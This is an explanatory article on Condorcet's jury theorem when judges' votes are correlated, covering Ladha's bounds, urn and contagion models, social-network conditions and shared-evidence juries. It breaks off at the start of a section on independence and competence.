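# Condorcet's jury theorem with correlated votes, and the effective number of independent judges

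## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say, and what does it assume?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about how often a majority vote picks the right answer when a group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Suppose that each member is right more often than wrong, and that one member's mistakes have no bearing on another's. Then the majority in a group of three is right more often than one member alone, a group of nine does better still, and the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the result in 1785 in a treatise on the probability of majority decisions, with courts and assemblies in mind. Political theorists now cite the theorem in defence of democracy, and computer scientists rely on it when they have several machine-learning models vote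 on an answer.

The theorem's weakest assumption is that jurors make mistakes independently. Jurors hear the same witnesses and economists learn the same theories, so when one of them is wrong the others often are too, and a hundred such people may be only as accurate as a handful of independent ones. Since the 1980s, mathematicians and political scientists have studied how much of the theorem still holds when votes are correlated. The problem has become more practical now that people ask several AI models the same question and compare the replies. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) observe in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that this amounts to convening a panel.

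Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, ranks Condorcet's 495-page treatise among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Laplace gave the first formal proof of the theorem in 1812, and scholars then forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the mid-twentieth century. The modern version is much simpler than Condorcet's.

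### The theorem and its proof

A *judge* is anyone or anything that gives a verdict on a question with a correct answer, such as a juror or an AI model. A judge's *competence*, p, is the probability that the judge is right. *Majority accuracy*, Pₙ, is the probability that more than half of a group of n judges are right, where n is odd to rule out ties. The theorem assumes that the judges are independent and all have the same competence p, with p above one half. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy rises as the group grows, which is known as *increasing reliability*, and approaches 1 as n goes to infinity, which is known as *infallibility*.

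Because the judges are independent, the probability that a particular set of k judges is right and everybody else is wrong is p multiplied by itself k times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself n − k times. Counting the sets of each size, and adding up over every k that makes a majority, gives the binomial formula:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The same sum for other groups gives these figures:

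| Competence of each judge | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.733 | about 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.525 | about 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.267 | about 0.02 |

To see why majority accuracy rises, add two judges to a group and ask when they can change the result. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, build a short proof on this step. Two newcomers matter only when the existing group stands one vote from the other outcome. If the correct side leads by one vote, the newcomers spoil the result only if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². If the correct side trails by one vote, they rescue the result only if both are right, which has probability p². Weighing those two events by how often each kind of close vote occurs, and writing n = 2m + 1, the net gain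 comes to

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

The right-hand side is positive when p is above one half, so each extra pair of judges makes a correct majority more likely. With p = 0.6, going from one judge to three raises the probability of a correct majority by 0.048, and going from three to five raises it by 0.035.

Infallibility in the limit follows from the law of large numbers, the principle that the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. With 101 judges of competence 0.6, the share who are right has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so one half is two standard deviations below the expected value. With 10,000 judges the standard deviation is a tenth of that, and a wrong majority is extremely unlikely. Shteingart and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability of a wrong majority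 is at most 4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²), which is 24/n when p = 0.6. For 101 judges this bound is 24%, while the true probability is about 2%, but the bound goes to zero as n grows, which is enough for the proof. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) credits Condorcet with the other half of the theorem, the steady rise in the majority's accuracy as judges are added, because mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers in 1785.

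When judges are barely better than a coin flip, it takes a larger group to make the majority reliable. If each judge has a competence of 0.51, the majority in a group of 101 is right with a probability of only about 0.58. But Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that with 100,000 such voters the probability is about 0.99999999987, and 100,000 is small for a national electorate.

A very reliable majority can still face frequent dissent. For 20 independent AI advisers who are each right 90% of the time, Sasahara and colleagues put the majority's chance of being right above 99.999%, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. If a panel of this quality is nearly always unanimous, then probably either the questions are easy or its members tend to be wrong on the same ones.

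### What the theorem takes for granted

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each judge picks one of exactly two options, and that one of them is correct however the group votes. A murder trial fits, because the defendant either did it or did not. A vote on the best flavour of ice cream probably does not fit. Whether moral and political questions fit is disputed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that the theorem needs no particular theory of moral truth, only a standard of correctness that does not depend on the voting. The result also extends to more than two options. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that if each judge is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the option with the most votes in a very large group is almost certainly correct. With many options, this can hold even when each judge is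 wrong most of the time.

The premise that competence exceeds one half matters far more. When competence is below one half, the factor (2p − 1) in the formula for the gain is negative, so each extra pair of judges makes the majority less accurate. The bottom row of the table mirrors the top one, and a majority of 101 judges of competence 0.4 is right only about 2% of the time. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) covers all three cases. As judges are added, majority accuracy approaches 1 if competence is above one half, approaches 0 if it is below, and does not change if it is exactly one half.

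Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that systematic incompetence is unstable, since a judge who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse all her verdicts and be usually right. That seems correct for a judge who is usually wrong on every kind of question and finds out. It doesn't help a judge who does well in general but badly on certain questions, and who can't tell which questions those are.

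The classical theorem also assumes that every judge has the same competence. Owen and colleagues prove that even without this assumption, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that the average competence is above one half. A small group that meets this condition can still do worse than chance. In their example, three judges with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time because the perfect judge needs at least one of the other two to vote correctly. Adding a judge can also make a group less reliable if the newcomer is much worse than the existing members.

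The theorem also assumes, usually without stating it, that judges vote sincerely. This assumption can fail even when a judge wants the group to be right. If she notices that her vote matters only when the others split evenly, she can have reason to vote against her own opinion.

### Independence, and how to measure its absence

Judges are *independent* when learning that some of them were right or wrong does not change the probability that the others are right. For two judges of competence p, this means that both are right with probability p × p. Condorcet saw that the members of real assemblies might not be independent. Urken's list of topics from the fourth part of the treatise includes the influence that members have on each other's votes, and the custom of counting the majority opinion of a set of relatives as a single vote.

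Judges who don't influence each other can still fail to be independent if they rely on the same information, so a secret ballot or separate rooms are not enough to guarantee independence. Suppose two neighbours who never speak each predict every morning whether it will rain. On an independently chosen random half of mornings, each follows the forecast on the same radio station, and on the other half a private hunch. The forecast is right 60% of the time, and so are the hunches, which are independent of each other and of the forecast. Each neighbour is then right on 60% of mornings. But each has an 80% chance of being right when the forecast is right, and a 30% chance when it is wrong. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 42% of mornings, compared with 36% if their predictions were independent.

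The table shows how often each combination occurs, with the figures for independent judges in parentheses.

| | Second neighbour right | Second neighbour wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour right | 0.42 (0.36) | 0.18 (0.24) | 0.60 |
| First neighbour wrong | 0.18 (0.24) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Each neighbour predicts rain as accurately as before, but they are now both wrong on 22% of mornings instead of 16%.

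The usual summary of such a table is the *correlation* between the two judges' being right, written ρ. Call the four cells a (both right), b and c (only one right) and d (both wrong). Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, who compare ten ways of measuring how differently a set of automatic classifiers behave, give the formula

$$\rho = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

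When both judges have the same competence p, this simplifies to (a − p²) / (p(1 − p)). For the neighbours that is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the general rule for arrangements like theirs, where each judge follows a shared source with probability π, everyone including the source has competence p, and the private opinions are independent. Both judges are right with probability p² + π²p(1 − p), and their correlation is π². Judges who follow the same source half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25.

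A correlation of 0 means the two judges are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Between these values, ρ measures how much you can infer about one judge's result from the other's. Learning that the first neighbour was right this morning raises the probability that the second was right from 0.60 to 0.70, and learning that the first was wrong lowers it to 0.45. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) note in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* that if every pair in a group has a correlation of 1, the group is statistically equivalent to one judge, however many members it has.

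Judges can agree often even when their correlation is zero. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. A high rate of agreement among good judges is therefore weak evidence of dependence unless we account for their accuracy.

The radio forecast is a *common cause*, something that influences several judges at once. Shared evidence is the most familiar kind, but a common cause need not carry any information: Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine economists whose predictions get worse in weather that gives them headaches. Judges with a common cause can still be *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once some further fact is fixed. Here that fact is whether the forecast was right. On mornings when it was, each neighbour is right 80% of the time and both are right 64% of the time, which is 0.8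 × 0.8. So if you already know whether the forecast was right, you learn nothing about one neighbour from the other.

Most modern versions of the theorem assume that votes are independent conditional on the correct answer, usually called the state of the world. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare this to a coin whose bias depends on the state, with one toss for each judge. Early tosses give evidence about the state, so they help predict later tosses, but only for an observer who does not already know the state. Conditioning on the state therefore removes the harmless dependence that arises because the judges are all tracking the same truth. It does not remove dependence caused by the radio forecast or any other common cause.

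If the theorem's premises held, the electorate of any large democracy would be practically infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact, but real electorates make mistakes on such questions. Since people are plausibly right somewhat more often than wrong, scholars such as Dietrich and Spiekermann concluded that the independence assumption must be false.

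## How reliable is a majority whose members' votes are correlated?

When votes are correlated, a majority is often still more accurate than one judge alone, but its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows only under much stricter conditions than when votes are independent. Krishna Ladha and Sven Berg proved the main early results in papers published between 1992 and 1996.

### How much correlation can a majority tolerate?

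Correlation does not change how many correct votes a group can expect, but it makes the number swing more widely. If n judges have competence p, the expected number of correct votes is np. If ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges, the variance of the number (its average squared distance from np) is

$$\sigma^2 = n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The factor in square brackets equals 1 for independent judges. For 101 judges with an average correlation of 0.1 it equals 11, so the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is more than three times as large as it would be if they were independent.

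The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls short of np by at least d = n(p − ½). By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of such a shortfall is at most σ²/(σ² + d²). The majority is therefore right with a probability of at least

$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2}$$

Ladha proved this in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result in a form that also covers judges of unequal competence, with p as their average. The majority is sure to beat its average member if this guaranteed accuracy exceeds p. Solving for the correlation gives Ladha's condition:

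$$\rho < 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p-0.25}{p^2}$$

For a very large group, the right-hand side is close to (1 − 1/(2p))², which is about 0.03 when competence p is 0.6, 0.14 when it is 0.8, and 0.20 when it is 0.9.

These ceilings are low, and many groups that exceed them still have a majority that is more accurate than its members. Ladha's inequality uses only the expected value and the variance, so it must hold for the worst voting pattern with those values. Even independent judges with a competence of 0.6 fail the condition in any group of 35 or fewer, although their majority is more accurate than they are. For 101 such judges, the inequality guarantees an accuracy of at least 81%, while the true figure is about 98%.

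Negative correlation helps the majority, because one judge's mistake then tends to coincide with another's success. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case, a group in which exactly a bare majority, randomly chosen each time, is right on every question. In a group of 101, 51 members are right on each question, so the majority is always right even though each member is right only 50.5% of the time.

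Ladha saw this as an argument for free speech. His condition depends on the average correlation over all pairs of judges, so negative correlation between some judges can offset positive correlation between others. Suppose that the members of a large school of thought are each right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.3, well above the ceiling of 0.14. Suppose half of them are then replaced by members of an opposed school, who are just as competent and as correlated among themselves, but whose correlation with the original school is −0.1. The average correlation falls to about 0.1, and the majority is sure to beat its members. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, applies the same reasoning to adversarial trials and to parliaments divided into parties. He also warns that the correlation inside each faction may reduce the majority's reliability more than the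 opposition between factions increases it.

Opposed schools can cancel the average correlation in a large electorate, but they can't push it far below zero. Because the variance of the vote total can't be negative, the average correlation among n equally competent judges is at least −1/(n − 1), which is −0.01 for 101 judges. The argument also assumes that the schools are wrong on different questions, since disagreeing about other things does not correct a mistake they share.

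### When judges influence one another

Berg in 1993 and Ladha in 1995 used urns to model judges whose verdicts affect later verdicts. Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black balls, and each judge in turn draws one. A white ball means that the judge is right. If each judge puts the ball back, the judges are independent and each has a competence of 0.6.

Suppose instead that each judge keeps the ball. The number of correct votes then has a hypergeometric distribution. A judge who draws white leaves fewer white balls for the others, so the second judge is right with probability 2/4 if the first was right and 3/4 if the first was wrong. The difference between these two probabilities is the correlation, −0.25. Five judges draw every ball in the urn, so exactly three of them are right and the majority is always correct. A larger group needs a larger urn, but as long as 60% of the balls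 are white, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1 as the group grows.

A Pólya–Eggenberger urn is a simple model of contagion among judges. The urn starts with three balls of one colour for the right verdict and two of another for the wrong one. Each judge draws a ball, votes according to its colour, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Every judge has a competence of 0.6, but the second is right with probability 4/6 if the first was right and 3/6 if not, so their votes have a correlation of 1/6. Three judges are all right with probability 3/5 × 4/6 × 5/7, or 0.286, and exactly two are right with probability 0.343. Their majority is therefore right with probability 0.629, compared with 0.648 for three independent judges. However many judges draw from this urn, their majority's accuracy never exceeds 11/16, or about 0.69.

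Pivato similarly concludes from the urn results that large groups remain nearly certain to be right when judges keep the balls they draw, but not under contagion. Berg proved that under contagion the majority is still more accurate than a single judge whenever competence exceeds one half, as Braha and de Aguiar recount in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). But using a model that isolates the dependence between pairs of voters, Berg found in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (1996) that when this dependence is fairly strong, adding voters does not always improve the group's decisions.

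### A success rate drawn at random

Ladha's 1993 paper replaced particular urn models with a general condition. Judges are *interchangeable* if the probability of any pattern of right and wrong verdicts depends only on how many judges are right, not on which ones. Among three interchangeable judges, for example, the probability that only Anna is right equals the probability that only Carl is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the condition can describe an observer's limited knowledge, since someone with no information that distinguishes the judges can treat them as interchangeable, however much they differ in reality.

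Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem in 1937 which implies that such judges, if drawn from a large population, behave almost like independent judges whose shared competence can change from one question to the next. Suppose there are a million interchangeable judges, and 700,000 of them are right about today's question. Because the judges are interchangeable, a panel of nine is like nine balls drawn at random from an urn with 700,000 white balls and 300,000 black ones. Removing nine balls hardly changes the urn, so the draws are almost independent, and each has a 70% chance of being white. The larger the population, the closer the draws come to being independent. If only 30% of the population are right about tomorrow's question, the panel will then behave like nine independent judges of competence 0.3.

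Interchangeable judges from an unlimited supply behave as if a success rate R were drawn at random for the question and each judge then voted independently, with probability R of being right. This can fail when the supply is limited. For example, judges who draw right and wrong votes from an urn without replacement until it is empty are also interchangeable, but no further judge can join them, and no random success rate would reproduce their votes.

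The correlation follows in a few steps. Over all questions, a judge's competence p is the average of R. On a question with success rate R, two judges are both right with probability R², so over all questions they are both right with a probability equal to the average of R². If we subtract p², the probability for independent judges, what remains is the variance of R. Dividing by p(1 − p), as in the formula for two judges of equal competence, gives

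$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is 0 if every question has the same success rate, and it is 1 if the rate is always either 0 or 1. It is never negative, because a variance is never negative.

The same reasoning shows how accurate a large majority can be. On a question with a success rate above one half, the law of large numbers makes a big majority almost certainly right. On a question with a rate below one half it is almost certainly wrong, and at exactly one half it is a coin toss. As the group grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to

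$$\Pr(R > \tfrac12) + \tfrac12 \Pr(R = \tfrac12)$$

In the urn with contagion, the share of white draws settles at a level that varies from run to run. That level exceeds one half with probability 11/16, which is why the majority's reliability has a limit of 0.69.

Suppose judges are each right with probability 0.8 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%. The second group are *misleading cases*, where something the judges have in common makes each more likely to be wrong than right. Competence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The variance of the success rate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576, and dividing by 0.68 × 0.32 gives a correlation of about 0.26. The majority of three such judges is right with probability 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738. The table compares groups of these judges with independent judges of the same competence.

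| | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 101 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated judges (ρ ≈ 0.26) | 0.680 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| Independent judges | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.875 | above 0.999 | 1 |

Nine of these correlated judges provide 90% of the improvement that any number of them could. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right on ordinary questions but more likely to be wrong on misleading ones. The majority is more accurate than its individual members at every group size, even though the correlation is far above Ladha's 1992 ceiling, which is 0.07 for a very large group of this competence.

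A large majority is also weaker evidence here than it would be if the judges were independent. In a big group, about 80% of the judges agree on any given question, because about 80% are right on ordinary questions and about 80% are wrong on misleading ones. Someone who sees only the vote count can't tell which kind of question it was, and should put the chance that the majority is right at 80%. If the judges were independent and had a competence of 0.68, a majority of 80 to 20 would almost certainly be right.

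A larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one, even when each member is right more than half the time. This happens with the neighbours who follow the same radio forecast on half of all mornings and a private hunch on the others. Each neighbour is right with probability 0.8 when the forecast is right, which happens 60% of the time, and 0.3 when it is wrong. If a whole town predicts rain this way, one resident is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 62.4%, and a majority of five 63.0%. In larger groups, accuracy declines towards 60%, the accuracy of the forecast itself, because a small group can outvote a wrong forecast by luck but a large one almost never does.

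Ladha excluded such cases by restricting the distribution of the success rate. He required the rate either to exceed one half always, to have a symmetric distribution with a single peak above one half, or to follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with a mean above one half. In each case he proved that the majority does better than a single judge. Dietrich and Spiekermann note a small exception, a group whose members are never wrong, and generalise the result. They show that majority accuracy never falls as the group grows if a success rate of one half plus any given amount is at least as probable as a rate of one half minus that amount. The 80/20 judges meet this condition, since a rate of 0.8 is more probable than a rate of 0.2. The townspeople fail it, because a rate of 0.3 occurs on 40% of mornings and a rate of 0.7 never occurs.

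The majority of a large group can be almost always right even when the judges' votes are positively correlated. For example, if each judge has a success rate of 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the other half, the correlation between votes is 0.12, but no cases are misleading because the success rate is always above one half. For interchangeable judges, the limit of the majority's accuracy as the group grows depends on how often misleading cases occur. Correlation is a poor guide to that frequency, and groups with the same competence and the same correlation can have different limits.

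### Large groups whose correlations stay local

Interchangeable judges are all equally correlated, however large the group, whereas most people in a real society have no contact with each other. Pivato proves that the majority in a large group is again almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks to zero as the group grows, and each voter's competence exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Covariance is the unscaled form of correlation, equal to ρp(1 − p) for two judges of equal competence p. Ladha proved a very similar result for votes between two options in 1992, and Pivato's version also covers votes between many options and estimates of quantities, where the group takes the average.

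This follows from the variance of the share of judges who are right, which is σ²/n² and, in a large group, close to the average covariance between two judges' votes. If that covariance goes to zero as the group grows, the share settles at the average competence, which is above one half. With a random success rate, the share never settles there, because the covariance doesn't shrink. For any two of the 80/20 judges it is 0.0576, whatever the size of the group.

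A large electorate can be reliable even when each vote is strongly correlated with many others. Suppose a million voters each have a competence of 0.51 and belong to independent circles of 151 people, with a correlation of 0.5 between the votes of any two people in the same circle. Each vote is then correlated with 150 others and independent of the remaining 999,849, so the average correlation is 0.000075. The standard deviation of the share who are right is about 0.44 percentage points, nearly nine times what it would be if all the votes were independent. But 51% is still more than two standard deviations above one half, so the majority is right about 99% of the time.

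If the circles disappear and a nationwide influence instead gives every pair of voters a correlation of 0.01, the success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 51%. If it is roughly normally distributed, the majority is right only about 58% of the time, even with a billion voters. A weak influence that reaches everyone can reduce the reliability of a large electorate's majority far more than a strong influence confined to small circles.

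Pivato works out which social networks satisfy his condition. If people are correlated only with their direct contacts, the condition holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if some people, such as bloggers and celebrities, have huge numbers of contacts. In many social networks the proportion of people with k contacts falls roughly as 1/k raised to some power, and the condition holds whenever that power exceeds 2, as it typically does. The condition fails if any two people have the same fixed chance of being in contact however large the society is, because everyone's number of contacts then grows in proportion to the population.

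Correlation may also extend beyond direct contacts, as long as it fades with distance faster than the number of people at that distance grows. On a square grid, a person has 4r others at distance r, so the correlation only needs to shrink by some constant factor at every step. In a branching network where everyone has three contacts, the number of people doubles at every step, so the correlation must shrink by more than half each time.

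Discussion before the vote need not make a large group less reliable. Pivato represents discussion as averaging, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted mean of everybody's old opinions. The condition still holds after the discussion if each person's total weight in the others' opinions stays below one fixed limit, however large the society. A society within this limit can have opinion leaders, but no demagogue who strongly sways a large share of the population. Pivato leaves out anything that people might learn from each other's arguments, so his result doesn't show whether discussion can make the group more reliable.

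He doubts that modern democracies meet these conditions. In his networks, who talks to whom does not depend on what people think, but real people seek out those who agree with them, creating echo chambers that strengthen their biases. Most voters also get their information from a small number of media owners, so their errors share causes that do not weaken as the electorate grows. He suggests that governments should act more aggressively against concentrated media ownership. The requirement that every voter be better than chance is just as doubtful, since people overestimate spectacular risks such as terrorism and neglect less visible ones such as antibiotic resistance.

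Vanishing covariance is enough to make the majority almost certainly right, but it is not necessary. The judges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 are one example, and *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir, 2008) gives another. It interleaves a sequence of judges who are always right with a sequence of arbitrarily correlated ones, so that the infallible judges always form the majority. The average covariance stays positive, yet the majority is never wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows that correlated errors do no harm among judges whose votes cannot change the result.

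### Voters who copy one another

Braha and de Aguiar derive the correlation from how voters influence each other. In their 2026 model, ordinary voters have no information of their own, and a few committed leaders never change their minds. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults a leader or another ordinary voter, then adopts that person's opinion with probability r and the opposite opinion with probability 1 − r. This repeats until the distribution of opinions settles, and then everyone votes.

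In one of Braha and de Aguiar's examples, three leaders are on the correct side and two are on the wrong side. If voters always copy (r = 1), the number of correct votes has the same distribution as in the urn with three white balls, two black balls and contagion. Each voter is right 60% of the time, any two voters have a correlation of 1/6, and the majority's accuracy approaches 0.69 as the number of voters grows. If the voters consulted only the leaders, their votes would be independent, and the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right. Braha and de Aguiar prove that when everyone can consult everyone else, the correct side has more leaders, and r is between one half and 1, the majority is less accurate than it would be if voters consulted only the leaders. It is still more accurate than a single voter.

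A little contrariness reduces accuracy more. If voters take the opposite view 5% of the time, then with 1,001 voters and the same five leaders, each voter is right only 50.4% of the time, and the majority about 54% of the time. Both figures fall toward 50% as the electorate grows. As support for the correct answer spreads, more people encounter it and react against it, which gradually cancels the leaders' influence.

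The correlation between voters also goes to zero in this case, and is below 0.01 for 1,001 voters, so the average covariance vanishes as Pivato requires. The majority still fails because competence does not stay a fixed margin above one half. According to Arrhenius and Markström, a majority of independent judges can still succeed when competence falls towards one half as the group grows, but only if the margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Here it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, too fast for the growing number of votes to compensate.

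Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters, each with about eight contacts, in four kinds of network, and compared three of them with the fourth, a random network. Where a few highly connected people serve as hubs, votes were more strongly correlated than in the random network and majorities were less accurate, probably because the hubs act as additional opinion leaders. Where voters sit in a ring and talk only to their nearest neighbours, correlations were weaker and majorities more accurate. Adding a few random long-distance contacts to the ring preserved most of this advantage, but adding more eroded it. In all four networks, the majority was less accurate than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders.

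The hubs are the main difference from Pivato, in whose networks a few people with very many contacts do no harm as the society grows without bound. The results are compatible, because an electorate of 501 is small enough for a single hub to reach a sizeable fraction of the voters. Much of the harm from discussion also comes from the model's assumptions. Its voters can only imitate or contradict each other, whereas people in a real discussion may offer evidence that changes others' minds.

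## Why do judges who never influence one another make the same mistakes?

Judges who have never communicated can still make the same mistakes, because they may all have relied on the same misleading evidence or theory. From 2004 onwards Franz Dietrich, working with Christian List and later with Kai Spiekermann, analysed how such common causes arise and how much of Condorcet's theorem still holds when they are present.

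### A jury that hears the same evidence

Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors conclude that the person must have been there. By Condorcet's theorem, a large enough jury would still almost certainly reach the right verdict. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find this puzzling, because any additional jurors would have the same misleading evidence.

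They trace the puzzle to an unstated assumption about what causes the votes. Condorcet's model fits a jury whose members each inspect the crime scene from a different angle and come back with a separate clue. In a real trial, the state of the world (whether the defendant is guilty) affects the evidence, and the evidence affects every vote:

$$\text{separate clues: state} \to \text{votes} \qquad\qquad \text{shared evidence: state} \to \text{evidence} \to \text{votes}$$

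Evidence here means everything the jurors can see and hear, including the testimony, the defendant's smile and the jury's own discussion. Jurors may interpret it differently, and some may miss parts of it, but none has any other access to the facts. Most legal systems require a juror who has a private clue to ignore it. Some evidence is not an effect of the crime, such as the defendant's purchase of a gun two days before the murder. The model still applies, provided that the defendant's guilt affects the votes only through the evidence.

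Dietrich and List compare the jurors with an ideal observer, who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty but draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 20% of trials, and that each juror independently agrees with the ideal observer 80% of the time. If you know what the evidence was, knowing one juror's vote doesn't help you predict another's.

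If you know only that the defendant is guilty, each vote helps you predict the next. Each juror initially has a 32% chance of wrongly voting to acquit. If the first juror does so, the probability that the evidence is misleading rises from 20% to 50%, and the second juror's chance of being wrong rises from 32% to 50%. After ten wrong votes, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, and the eleventh juror has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the votes were independent given whether the defendant is guilty, as Condorcet's theorem requires, that chance would still be 32%.

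In a very large jury, the law of large numbers makes the majority almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The majority is then right whenever the evidence is not misleading, so its accuracy tends to 80%. These jurors behave like the 80/20 judges discussed earlier, and the model explains why some cases mislead them. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself. The limit doesn't depend on the jurors' skill, as long as each is more likely than not to read any body of evidence as the ideal observer would. A jury whose members do this 95% of the time has the same limit as one whose members do it 55% of the time, but it gets close to that limit with far fewer members.

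Shared evidence also limits what a court can conclude from a unanimous verdict. Suppose the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial. If twelve independent jurors, each right 68% of the time, all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about 8,500 to 1. If the twelve share evidence that misleads in 20% of trials, the odds are 4 to 1. A unanimous jury of three would justify a 79% belief in guilt, and no larger jury could justify more than 80%. Dietrich and List point out that a court which requires 95% certainty could then never convict, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously to do so.

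Real courts can meet such a standard only if their evidence seldom incriminates the innocent. If the evidence points to guilt in 80% of cases with a guilty defendant, a 95% standard requires that it do so in no more than about 4% of cases with an innocent one.

The premise about how jurors read evidence may be wrong. If all the jurors have the same exaggerated faith in eyewitnesses, most of them may misread evidence that an ideal observer would read correctly. A larger jury would then be more likely to adopt the misreading, and its accuracy would approach a limit below 80% as it grew. Shared biases can therefore be a common cause of mistakes, as shared evidence can.

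### Other common causes

In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things tend to occur together and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we fix all their common causes. Philosophers now call this the common cause principle. For example, coughing and tiredness are correlated because flu causes both, but if flu is their only common cause, they are not correlated among people who all have it.

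*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, applies the principle to votes. In its main example, a government sees US house prices fall in late 2007 and asks a group of economic advisers whether a recession is imminent. It keeps the advisers from communicating and adopts the majority view. The advisers still rely on the same public data, which may make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also share a theoretical assumption, such as that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) have low correlations. Circumstances with no bearing on the question, like the headache weather mentioned earlier, can also sway their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds shared language, concepts and methods, which shape how people see a problem before they look at any data.

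Shared causes, such as common data or theory, usually produce positive correlation. If one adviser is right, the data and theory probably favour the truth in this case, so the other advisers are more likely to be right too. Private causes, such as a bad night's sleep or a domestic argument, do not have this effect because each affects only one adviser. A majority can average out mistakes with private causes, but advisers who use the same flawed data will mostly be wrong together.

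To work out how often the majority is right, we have to fix the right answer as well as the common causes of the votes. Suppose the jurors in a poisoning case learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase makes murder more likely and makes the jurors suspicious, but the murder itself has no effect on their votes. Fixing the purchase makes the votes independent without settling whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore define the *problem* that a group faces as the state of the world together with all common causes of the votes.

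Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, work out which causal arrangements guarantee independence, assuming that no vote influences another:

| What we hold fixed | When this guarantees independent votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The votes have no common cause |
| The state | The state is the only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| The state and all common causes | The state does not itself result from separate votes or from their private causes |

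Holding only the state fixed, as most versions of Condorcet's theorem do, is therefore rarely enough.

The exception in the last row can help a group. Suppose two agents who cannot communicate are each watching a different suspect. The suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon, which each does independently on half of all days. Each agent predicts a meeting whenever his own suspect leaves. Their predictions are independent, and each agent is right 75% of the time. But both are right only 50% of the time, compared with 56% if their errors were independent too. When one agent is wrong, his suspect has left and the other has stayed at home, so the other agent is right. *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) shows that this holds more generally. When judges interpret existing information and their interpretations are independent, their correctness is negatively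 correlated. This requires judges who look at different parts of the question and have nothing else in common, and the advisers of 2007 did not meet those conditions.

### The tension between independence and competence

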